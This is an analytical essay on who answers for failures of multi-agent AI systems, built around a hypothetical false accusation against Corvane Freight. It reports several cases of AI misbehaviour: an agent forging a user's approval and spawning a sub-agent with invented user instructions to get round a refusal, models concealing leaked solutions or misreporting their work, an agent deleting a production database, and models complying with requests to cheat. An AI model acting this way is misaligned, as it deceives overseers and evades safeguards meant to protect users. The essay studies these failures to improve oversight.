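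A program that names the right agent two times in three can help an engineer decide where to look first, but its output is weak evidence for making a company pay. Corvane's lawyers would need to know both which agent failed and what kind of error it made, because the kind of error distinguishes a faulty model from a faulty instruction. Programs score lowest when they have to identify both.

### Whose fault a missed check is

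The experts who label the runs need a rule for deciding which step is decisive, and the rule differs between benchmarks. Suppose one agent invents a date at step 4, and an agent assigned to catch such errors misses it at step 6.

Under the rule in Who&When, the decisive step is the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) writes this out formally. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*(*i*) be the run that would have followed if somebody had corrected step *i*. The decisive step is then

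*i*\* = the smallest *i* for which *Z*(*τ*(*i*)) = 0

One way to trace a failure to a single agent is to find a step whose correction would have made the run succeed. For example, if an agent invented a date at step 4 and correcting it would have made the run succeed, that agent is at fault. Several steps in the same run can meet this condition, and choosing the earliest is a convention.

Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. The run can recover as long as a checking agent still has the job of catching the error, so the decisive step is step 6 and the checking agent is at fault.

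A third benchmark, LongRCA, uses the earliest uncorrected error that led to the failure. *CoLFA* (2026) describes its rule for handoffs. The fault lies with the agent that gave the instruction if the instruction already contained the error, and with the recipient if it departed from a sound instruction or added an error of its own.

Applied to the Corvane case, these rules point to different agents.

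| Benchmark | Decisive step | Agent at fault |
|---|---|---|
| LongRCA | Earliest error that nobody corrected | Whichever search agent's note came first |
| Who&When | Earliest error whose correction would have saved the result | The drafting agent |
| TraceElephant | Point at which failure became inevitable | The checking agent, if catching such errors was its job; otherwise an earlier agent |

The search agents are not at fault under the rule in Who&When, because correcting one note would have left the other uncorrected. The drafting agent could have prevented the failure on its own by asking for confirmation.

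Choosing a rule therefore means taking a view on who should be held responsible. A rule that traces a fault to the original error tends to place responsibility on the model's developer, while one that stops at the missed check places it on whoever set up the checking, in this case the firm. If different companies had supplied the agents, the choice of rule would determine which company appeared to be at fault. Chen and colleagues chose their rule to help engineers repair systems, and it suits that purpose because a checking agent that misses errors needs repair whatever caused them. Before adopting the same rule, a court would have to decide that the checking agent's owner had a duty to catch other companies' mistakes.

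None of these rules allows a fault to be assigned to the firm. The firm told the checking agent to compare the draft with the notes, and the agent did so correctly. An expert who has to choose one agent and one step will record a human designer's bad instruction as an agent's error.

Experts disagree even when they follow the same rule. Three people labelled TraceElephant's runs separately, then settled the doubtful cases by discussion. Before the discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *DoVer* (2025) relabelled runs from Who&When and also found some of the original labels uncertain, for instance because a run contained several attempts at the task.

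*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the experts' disagreements as information about the failure. *ASCon* (2026) allows several agents and steps to be at fault in the same run. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, avoids the problem by creating failures on purpose. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is certain only because the design gives it a single cause. A program that traces faults could do very well on these cases and still be useless when two agents that work properly on their own fail because of how somebody connected them.

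### What the record of a handoff must contain

Better programs will not help if the record lacks the evidence. To tell a faulty model from a faulty arrangement, an investigator has to know what each agent had received when the error occurred. If the drafting agent received the word "probably" and dropped it, the model is suspect, but if the software that passed on the notes cut the word while shortening them, the drafting agent did nothing wrong. A record of only the agents' outputs looks much the same in both cases.

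*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor must be able to establish from a usable record: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether anyone has altered the evidence. The paper proposes measures for each, and several of these measures apply directly to handoffs.

*Action coverage* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and *record fidelity* is the share of necessary details that the record keeps about those actions. Suppose the Corvane run involved 12 relevant actions, such as searches and handoffs, and the log mentions all of them, so its coverage is 12/12, or 1. But if an investigator needs five details about each action (say, the instruction, the material received, the source opened, the output and the time) and the log keeps only the output and the time, its fidelity is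 2/5, or 0.4.

*Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions that an auditor can trace back to the person who started them. For a search in the Corvane case, the chain runs from the search agent to the orchestrator to the human director. If the log identifies the agent behind all 12 actions but links only three of them to the orchestrator's instructions and the director's task, completeness is 3/12, or 0.25. Nian and colleagues describe how such chains can break when a log records that one agent called an outside service but not that another agent had delegated the task to that agent.

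When several agents' combined work produces an outcome, an auditor has to reconstruct a network, rather than a single chain, showing whose output influenced whose action. This is difficult because ordinary logs record what each agent did but not what it relied on. For example, a log might show that a drafting agent received two notes before it wrote an accusation, but not whether it would have written the accusation after reading only one.

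The record must also let people check whether agents followed the firm's own rules. Suppose the firm allows an accusation of fraud only after an agent has confirmed the company's registration number. If the log has no field for registration numbers, nobody can tell afterwards whether the agents obeyed the rule, however much else the log contains. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable. They also want records to include retries, blocked attempts and approvals, because a report that passed on the first attempt is different from one that passed after the checking agent had rejected it twice.

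Finally, the firm that keeps the log may itself be at fault. To shift blame to the developer, it could delete from the log the instruction that told the checking agent not to open the court judgment. Nian and colleagues grade protection against tampering from 0, where anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed, to 3, where digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without trusting the firm.

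Keeping such records need not slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues tested software that inspects every tool call before it runs and writes a signed entry. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. However, the software recorded which agent made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it, and the dispute between developer and designer depends on that chain.

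Some evidence can survive without a log. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that somebody with the key can work out which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test, where the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, its agent-level score was 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method might show that the drafting agent wrote the accusation, but it could not show what that agent had read.

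Nian and colleagues built all of these tools themselves and have not yet fully audited a working system. Detailed records also contain personal data, which privacy law may require a company to limit or delete. A firm that researches suppliers would have to decide how long to keep its agents' notes on each person they looked up.

### When the record is complete and the question remains

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave, and they published the full chat logs. In one case, an agent deleted its owner's mail server because somebody else had asked it to keep a secret. Anyone can read what happened, but the paper still lists five parties that might be to blame: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of the agent software, and the company that trained the model.

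The paper adds that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's. Two of the agents received a message claiming that an attacker had taken over their owner's chat account. Both correctly treated the message as a trick, but they "confirmed" this by asking the same chat account, and each took the other's agreement as further proof. Either agent alone would have made the same weak check, but their agreement made them more confident in it, much as two matching notes did for the Corvane drafting agent. The study was exploratory, so it shows that such failures occur but not how often.

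Reid and colleagues point out that some failures arise between agents where no single organisation's controls apply. That is a serious problem when the agents belong to different companies, but it does not excuse the research firm, which could have recorded every handoff.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

To find out whether the model or the arrangement causes a fault, someone would have to change each separately and then both together. For the research firm, this would mean producing the same reports with the current model and with one retrained to distinguish similar names. Each model would be tested once with the current checking agent and once with a checking agent that opens the court judgment. The invented figures below show the number of false accusations per 1,000 reports.

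| Where the fault lies | No change | Retrained model only | Better checking only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | 20 | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| In the arrangement | 20 | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| Either change prevents it | 20 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Only both changes prevent it | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |

The top row would support holding the developer responsible, and the row below it would support holding the designer responsible. If either change prevents most of the harm on its own, either party could have stopped it, and the next questions are who knew about the danger and whose precaution cost less. If the harm is prevented only when both changes are made, neither party could have prevented it alone, and the case for dividing responsibility is strongest.

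The Corvane case as described fits the third row. Shen and colleagues have filled in part of such a table for their own tasks. Changing the model was almost enough in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but not in the news task, and nobody yet knows whether a better arrangement would be enough there. A convincing answer would require testing models from several developers in arrangements designed to keep constraints intact, with many repetitions. If the news result held for every model and disappeared once each ticket repeated the limit on misinformation, designers would have little defence.

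Neither party can easily run the experiment alone. The research firm can change its checks but cannot retrain the model, and the developer can retrain the model but may never see how its customers arrange their agents. Each also has a reason to avoid a test that might count against it. In a lawsuit, a court could order both to hand over their records, but the records would need to show what each agent received at every handoff, and someone would need to have decided to keep them before anything went wrong.

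## Whether people can oversee what they are asked to answer for

The view that a named person should sign each report, like the oversight duties in the EU AI Act, depends on people catching false sentences when they have enough time and evidence. If they do, the signatory can be held responsible, because they could have prevented the harm. If they usually don't, the signature only moves the blame from a company to one of its employees, who becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

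### Too much to read and too scattered to follow

Reid and colleagues describe two ways in which human oversight fails, even when one organisation controls every agent.

In *oversight saturation*, agents produce work faster than people can examine it. Reviewers get tired, come to trust the output and approve it by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skills needed to judge it. This can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through, so a firm may not notice that its reviewers are no longer checking the work.

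Suppose the research firm's agents write 40 reports in an eight-hour day, or five an hour, and each report has 150 passages that somebody could check. The number of passages is realistic. When people audited two scientific papers that a group of agents had written, they had 146 items to check in one and 257 in the other, according to *ScientistCrew* (2026). If each check takes two minutes, then

reviewers needed = passages per hour × minutes per check / 60 = 750 × 2 / 60 = 25

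The firm would need 25 people working without breaks. A single director has 12 minutes per report, or less than five seconds per passage. If the firm paid 25 reviewers, the agents might save it very little money. Doctors may already face this problem when AI drafts their replies to patients, because editing a draft can take longer than writing the reply, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

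In *oversight illegibility*, people can read each message but cannot piece together how the agents reached a result, because the reasoning is spread over many handoffs. The Corvane accusation came from two search notes, a draft and a check, and no single document showed that the word "probably" had been dropped. The agents behind the two audited papers generated 2.63 and 3.40 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130 hours to read all the text for one paper and 170 for the other, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

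Reviewers can skip that reading and look only at the finished text, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this does not reliably catch agents' errors. The audit gives an idea of which errors survive. None of the 260 numbers in the two papers was wrong, but 3 of the 86 claims were broader than the research supported. The auditors found these by going through the papers item by item, which the Corvane director had no time to do.

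### How well people check written work and decisions

The most encouraging evidence comes from medicine, where software drafts clinical notes from speech. *For the record*, a review of research on these tools, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. But doctors can usually compare a note with a consultation they took part in, whereas the Corvane director knew only what the agents had written about the supplier. Even doctors may struggle to notice omissions, because they have to remember what should have been there.

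Doctors also differ in how many notes they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use such software, 41% said they corrected nearly all of their notes and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Those who correct few notes may have better software or read less carefully, and a survey cannot show which.

People do much worse when a machine gives them its judgement first. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

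| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the percentages may not apply to a real product in a clinic.

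Automation bias was much weaker in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), where participants made an identification before they saw the AI's advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the US military academy 3.9% of the time. Committing to an answer first may have protected them. However, the experiment counted only people who followed bad advice. It did not measure how often people overlook an error that nothing draws their attention to, which was the Corvane director's situation.

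Laboratory studies may also exaggerate automation bias because the participants have little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find it all used experts on tasks like their usual work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

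These findings give some support to having a named signatory, whose reputation is at stake. But the radiologists were experts too, and a signatory with a motive to check may still lack the time or evidence to do so.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure. When faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident, typically after running generic checks that could not have revealed it. A false sentence in a report resembles the second kind of mistake because it causes no visible failure.

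In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise an agent on three web tasks at once. The person and the agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, not counting those that ran out of time or hit technical problems. One participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed the log, although the basket held only two. The study was small and its tasks were designed to cause errors, so the failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the Corvane director made the same mistake as the participant who ordered the pizza, relying on a record of the work without looking at the result.

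### When agents keep asking for approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests for permission to act. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. But when the agent presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected 39%. Plans come up less often and are easier to connect with what the user wants.

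Anthropic also tested whether people would stop a dangerous action. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, a person who catches one dangerous command in seven provides little protection, and fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers early in a session also missed most of the commands.

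Experienced users of coding agents tend to stop approving actions one at a time. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be a sensible way to supervise code, where many faults soon become visible. It suits reports less well, because a reader has to check a report's claims to find a false accusation.

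### Delegated dishonesty and misplaced blame

People can get dishonest work done by delegating it, without asking for dishonesty outright. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants to report ten die rolls that they saw in private. Participants earned six cents for reporting a six and one cent for reporting a one, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them.

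| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People were more likely to get a lie the less explicitly they had to ask for it. A manager who tells agents to produce reports that clients will find "decisive" is giving a similarly vague instruction. If the agents then overstate their findings, the manager can deny having asked for that. Holding people responsible only for the instructions they wrote would encourage them to be vague, so whoever sets a goal should also answer for the foreseeable ways of reaching it.

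In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for language models. In the die-roll task, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. The humans and models differed mainly in how often they complied. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions that called for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in a task about declaring income for tax. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most, but somebody has to write such a ban for each kind of task.

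The four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the result suggests that firms can lose a check on misleading reports without noticing. An employee who refuses to write such a report protects the people it describes. If agents that do not refuse replace that employee, the director who signs the report may be the only person left who could object.

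Observers tend to blame that person anyway. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues gave participants descriptions of fatal crashes of cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of the two had made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both had, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, people acting as jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too. An agent that attaches dozens of warnings to every report could therefore make its human reviewer look more culpable while making the important warning harder to find. Neither study tested whether the person had a realistic chance of preventing the harm, which a fair rule has to take into account.

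### What might make review work

The most obvious remedy is to *limit each reviewer's load*. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load and tracking approvals per hour, time spent per item and how often reviewers overrule the agents. Above that maximum, the firm would slow the agents down, pause less urgent work or add reviewers. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test suggests that shorter sessions would help, though they would not be enough.

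A firm that measures only speed is likely to set the maximum too high. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who believes drafts contain errors one-tenth as often as they do. In one example, the reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but once the extra missed errors are accounted for, each task takes 33.5 minutes more than it would with a well-informed reviewer.

Firms can also *sort the work by risk*, so that people check only what could do serious harm. Suppose 12 of the 150 passages in each report contain an accusation or could otherwise lose somebody business, and checking one against its original source takes five minutes. The firm then has 60 such passages to check each hour and needs 5 reviewers instead of 25. The sorting is the weak point. A rule that sends every accusation of fraud to a human would have caught the Corvane sentence, but no such rule can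 pick out a fact that the agents left out.

The firm would also have to decide when a type of passage is safe enough to leave unchecked. In Lijo's example, a missed error takes ten hours to deal with, and a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find one. Checking is worthwhile if at least about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the firm would have to audit 352 drafts without finding an error. It would have to audit many more if a missed error could be a false accusation that costs somebody 90,000 dollars.

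Better displays have a mixed record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Those who missed an error with the new screen were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old screen. Participants often defended wrong answers by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A tidy summary of the agent's steps can encourage this reasoning, but a full list is too long to read.

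The firm can use *planted errors* to test whether review works at all. It inserts known mistakes into the reviewers' queue, counts how many they catch, and removes the rest before anything reaches a client. Reid and colleagues also suggest having people examine past cases without time pressure and comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load. The difference shows how much reviewers miss because of that load. The planted errors should include omissions, which may be the hardest kind for both people and software to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on psychology papers with 100 planted errors, and the seven errors that no system caught were all deletions.

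Such tests provide evidence that is missing from ordinary records. A log may show that a human overruled a system but, according to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, not whether the person exercised real judgement or merely followed the procedure. The same is true of an approval.

Finally, reviewers need *real power to stop the work*. Reid and colleagues say this includes halting an agent, withdrawing its access to tools and reversing actions that have not yet taken effect. Reviewers of a report need to be able to hold it back past the deadline. Power alone may achieve little, though, because reviewers also have to notice that something is wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that use computers, in which the method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them.

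### When a reviewer should answer for a missed error

There is no agreed detection rate at which a reviewer becomes answerable for what they miss. A rate of 80% is defensible, if it is measured by planting errors of the same kind, with the reviewer's normal workload and material. At that rate a miss is an exception, so it is fair to ask the reviewer to explain it. The rate also seems achievable, given how many errors human checking removed from clinical notes. Below 50%, most errors get through whoever is checking, so a miss is better explained by the job than by the person, and whoever designed the job should answer for it. Between 50% and 80%, responsibility would depend on whether the reviewer took the steps a careful colleague would have taken.

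The test can use as few as 14 planted errors. A reviewer whose true detection rate was below 80% would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 14, or of catching at least 21 out of 22. With one planted error a day, the test would take about three to five working weeks.

To see what workload this allows, suppose a reviewer who focuses on the 12 riskiest passages takes 30 minutes on average to find a false accusation. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/30).

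| Reports per eight-hour day | Minutes per report | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 33% |
| 20 | 24 | 55% |
| 10 | 48 | 80% |
| 5 | 96 | 96% |

Under these assumptions, the firm could hold a reviewer answerable at about ten reports a day but not at 40. The real limit is probably lower, because the model assumes that attention stays constant. Lijo also did not test the model on people. The firm should therefore rely on how many planted errors its own reviewers catch instead of the formula. An outsider, such as an insurer or auditor, should choose the errors, because the firm has a reason to plant easy ones when a high detection rate moves responsibility from the firm to its employees.

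For the Corvane director, a fair planted error would be a report that attributes another company's court judgment to a supplier with a similar name. A director who receives only the finished text would have almost no chance of catching the error, however slowly they read, because the text contains no sign of it. They would have a good chance if they reviewed ten reports a day and each accusation came with the judgment attached.

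## When a system writes about itself

A reviewer can check a report on a supplier against a court judgment, but what agents write about themselves is harder to check. Suppose Corvane Freight's lawyers ask the research firm how the false accusation came about, and the director has the agents draft the reply, which may affect who pays. The agents write that two search agents found the judgment independently, that a checking agent verified the report, and that such mistakes are rare.

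AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale, because their models help test and review the documents describing those models' abilities and safety.

### Authorship, judgment and evidence

The drafting agent wrote the sentence "A checking agent verified the report." Once the director signs the letter, the sentence expresses the firm's judgment, and the firm must answer for it if it misleads Corvane. But the signature is not evidence that the sentence is true. The lawyers whom courts fined over invented citations had signed their filings too. In this case, the checking agent never opened the court judgment, so "verified" overstates what it did.

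Sometimes it is even unclear who the author is. In July 2026, Anthropic asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to review a near-final draft about the alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) of another model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 contains the text that Mythos 5 suggested publishing. Mythos 5 wrote it from Anthropic's point of view, with phrases such as "we asked a Claude model", and referred to itself as "the reviewer".

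The text ends with "We made revisions in response to this review." The revisions presumably came after the review, so either Mythos 5 wrote that sentence in anticipation or somebody at Anthropic added it. Who wrote it makes little difference to who is responsible, because Anthropic published the card under its own name. But the sentence is weaker evidence of revisions if it came from the model, which could only have expected them, than if it came from somebody who had made them.

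### What models contribute to safety documents

Anthropic published at least three such reviews in 2026. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary on the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quotes one from April. Another is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

For the July and September reviews, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal Slack channels, including nearly all the discussion of the assessment, and let it direct sub-agents. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out serious concerns, and requested a short opinion fit for publication, without competitively sensitive information. It also told the model to avoid reading earlier reviews so they would not influence it.

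| Model assessed | Reviewing model | Main criticisms | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (April) | Mythos Preview | Time pressure, unresolved questions, and less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models | Published the review in full |
| Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5 | Nothing on how the model behaves when directing other agents; understated figures on confident claims it later retracted | Revised the draft |
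| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | Mythos 5 | One incident appeared alone although staff had grouped it with two similar observations; incomplete list of blind spots | Defended its choices |

The criticisms are more informative than the overall verdicts, which were all favourable. Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote the prompt and decided what to publish, so praise from its own model is weak evidence. Outsiders can follow up a specific criticism. Readers learned only from the September review, for example, that staff had grouped the incident with two others. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe those two, and that it considered both less concerning than the one it had reported.

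The July criticism about directing other agents applies to the Corvane case. According to the review, internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 could pass its sub-agents' claims on to users without checking them. Anthropic promised to analyse such settings. In September it still described its automated audit's coverage of multi-agent scenarios as "relatively thin", so the review led to disclosure before it led to better tests.

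Models do even more of the testing. For Mythos 5.1, two AI investigators ran about 4,100 simulated test sessions, and Claude Opus 4.8 screened training episodes for cheating. Human experts read hundreds of transcripts. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic had another AI model review about 4,100 sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattery and false claims to have finished a task. When Anthropic reports that a model misleads users less often than its predecessor, the judgment is the company's, but it depends on how one AI system interpreted another's behaviour.

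OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 disclosed that the model had helped prepare the card by formatting, summarising and copy-editing text. Developers have little legal pressure to publish such details. Even the EU's duty to label AI-generated text exempts text that somebody has reviewed and takes responsibility for. So when a card doesn't say who drafted it, readers can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a given sentence.

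Developers can lose track of which model wrote a text. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. The next day the company removed a quotation attributed to that model, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had written it.

### How accurately models describe what they did

Models seldom contradict the record of their work outright. During training, Anthropic used a classifier to flag episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Opus 4.6. The true rates are probably higher, because it flags only clear-cut cases. If the research firm's agents had the same rate as Mythos 5.1, and five agents worked on each of 40 reports a day, the firm would get a false account about once every three days. The real figure could be much higher or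 lower, because training tasks differ from supplier reports.

Omissions are far more common. Anthropic gave its models programming tasks whose solution was already in the files, for instance in an earlier change that somebody had reversed. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user. The code might work, but a user who read the model's final message would probably think the model had solved the problem itself.

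*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports an experiment on whether older models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where the model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. A reader who relied on the reasoning to learn why the model chose an answer would usually have missed the hint's influence.

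Models can sometimes report their internal states, but not reliably. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions.

Newer models often write about this problem. Opus 5 frequently writes that it cannot introspect reliably, and Mythos 5.1 frequently writes that it may describe its situation positively only because it was trained to. These caveats are sensible, but they come from the same training, so they are not independent evidence either.

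Researchers can sometimes check a model's account against its internal activity. Anthropic uses a tool that translates this activity into ordinary language. The tool revealed cases where an early version of Mythos 5.1 appeared to treat a caveat as important but left it out of its answer. Another Claude model read the translations first, so people still had to review the findings.

Circumstances also affect what a model states. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.7's sense that it was being tested. Deception increased modestly, and in some transcripts the model fabricated data. Anthropic concluded that some of the model's apparent honesty might depend on circumstances that resemble a test.

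Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it had elsewhere identified as false, such as that the moon landing was fake, when the operator's instructions called for this and the model judged the harm to be low. An operator that tells its agents to describe its safeguards favourably may therefore get a description that the same model would dispute if asked neutrally.

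### Models that grade their own kind

An AI grader might also be lenient towards its own text. To test this, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, and told it that either Claude or another company's model had written them. Mythos 5.1 graded the same transcripts more leniently by 0.1 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written them. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, puts the bias below 0.2 points for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and reports a larger bias for the smaller model Haiku 4.5.

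A bias of that size would rarely change a verdict on a single transcript. It also largely cancels out when the same grader compares two Claude models, though not when it compares Claude with a competitor. But the test measures only the effect of telling the grader who the author is. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often recognise their own text without a label, and that the better a model was at this, the more it favoured that text.

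Shared blind spots are probably a bigger problem than favouritism. If a grader and the model it grades both confuse companies with similar names, the grader will approve the error even if it isn't biased towards similar models. Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so agreement between two Claude models is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

### The PocketOS agent's account of the deletion

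After a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database in April 2026, the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked it to explain. He published the answer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and had not checked this or read the cloud platform's documentation. It added that it should have asked Crane first.

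When a language model is asked why it did something, it reads the text of the session, if the software has kept it, and composes an explanation that fits. The answer resembles a report by somebody who has just read the log, whereas calling it a confession suggests that the agent remembered its reasons. Some parts of the answer are easier to check than others.

| The agent's statement | Evidence that could confirm it |
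|---|---|
| It did not check what the deletion would affect | The commands it ran beforehand |
| It did not read the documentation | A list of the pages and files it opened |
| It guessed that only the test environment was at risk | Reasoning it wrote before the deletion, if the software saved any |
| It should have asked first | The safety rules it had received |

The guess explains the incident but is the hardest statement to confirm. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent deleted our production database* (techyes, 2026) rightly advised caution because some of the details came from the chatbot.

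The explanation was also one-sided. In the parts Crane's readers quoted most, the agent blamed itself. Crane placed more weight on "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", and PocketOS also played a part, since the agent found a powerful access token in one of the company's files. A first-person apology can draw attention away from the roles of the vendors and PocketOS. Crane was not a neutral witness either, because he had a reason to blame his suppliers.

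Errors can grow as others summarise such accounts. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". The OECD marks that summary as AI-generated. Readers therefore rely on one AI system's summary of press reports that relied partly on another AI system's explanation.

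Logs are better evidence, but agents can write false statements into them too. Fable 5.1 once needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In another case, a sub-agent refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new sub-agent with instructions that claimed to come from the user and said the user had written the review personally. The user had only typed "post". A safeguard blocked the command. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. They are still a reason to have the software record who approved an action, because an agent trying to finish its task may supply the approval itself.

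### METR's review of the August risk report

People can also describe a system misleadingly, as an outside check on Anthropic showed in November 2026. In its public risk report that August, the company had acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than twofold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company's clearest tests no longer detected improvements, which left more room for judgement.

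*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that the evaluator METR had access to. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the research speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

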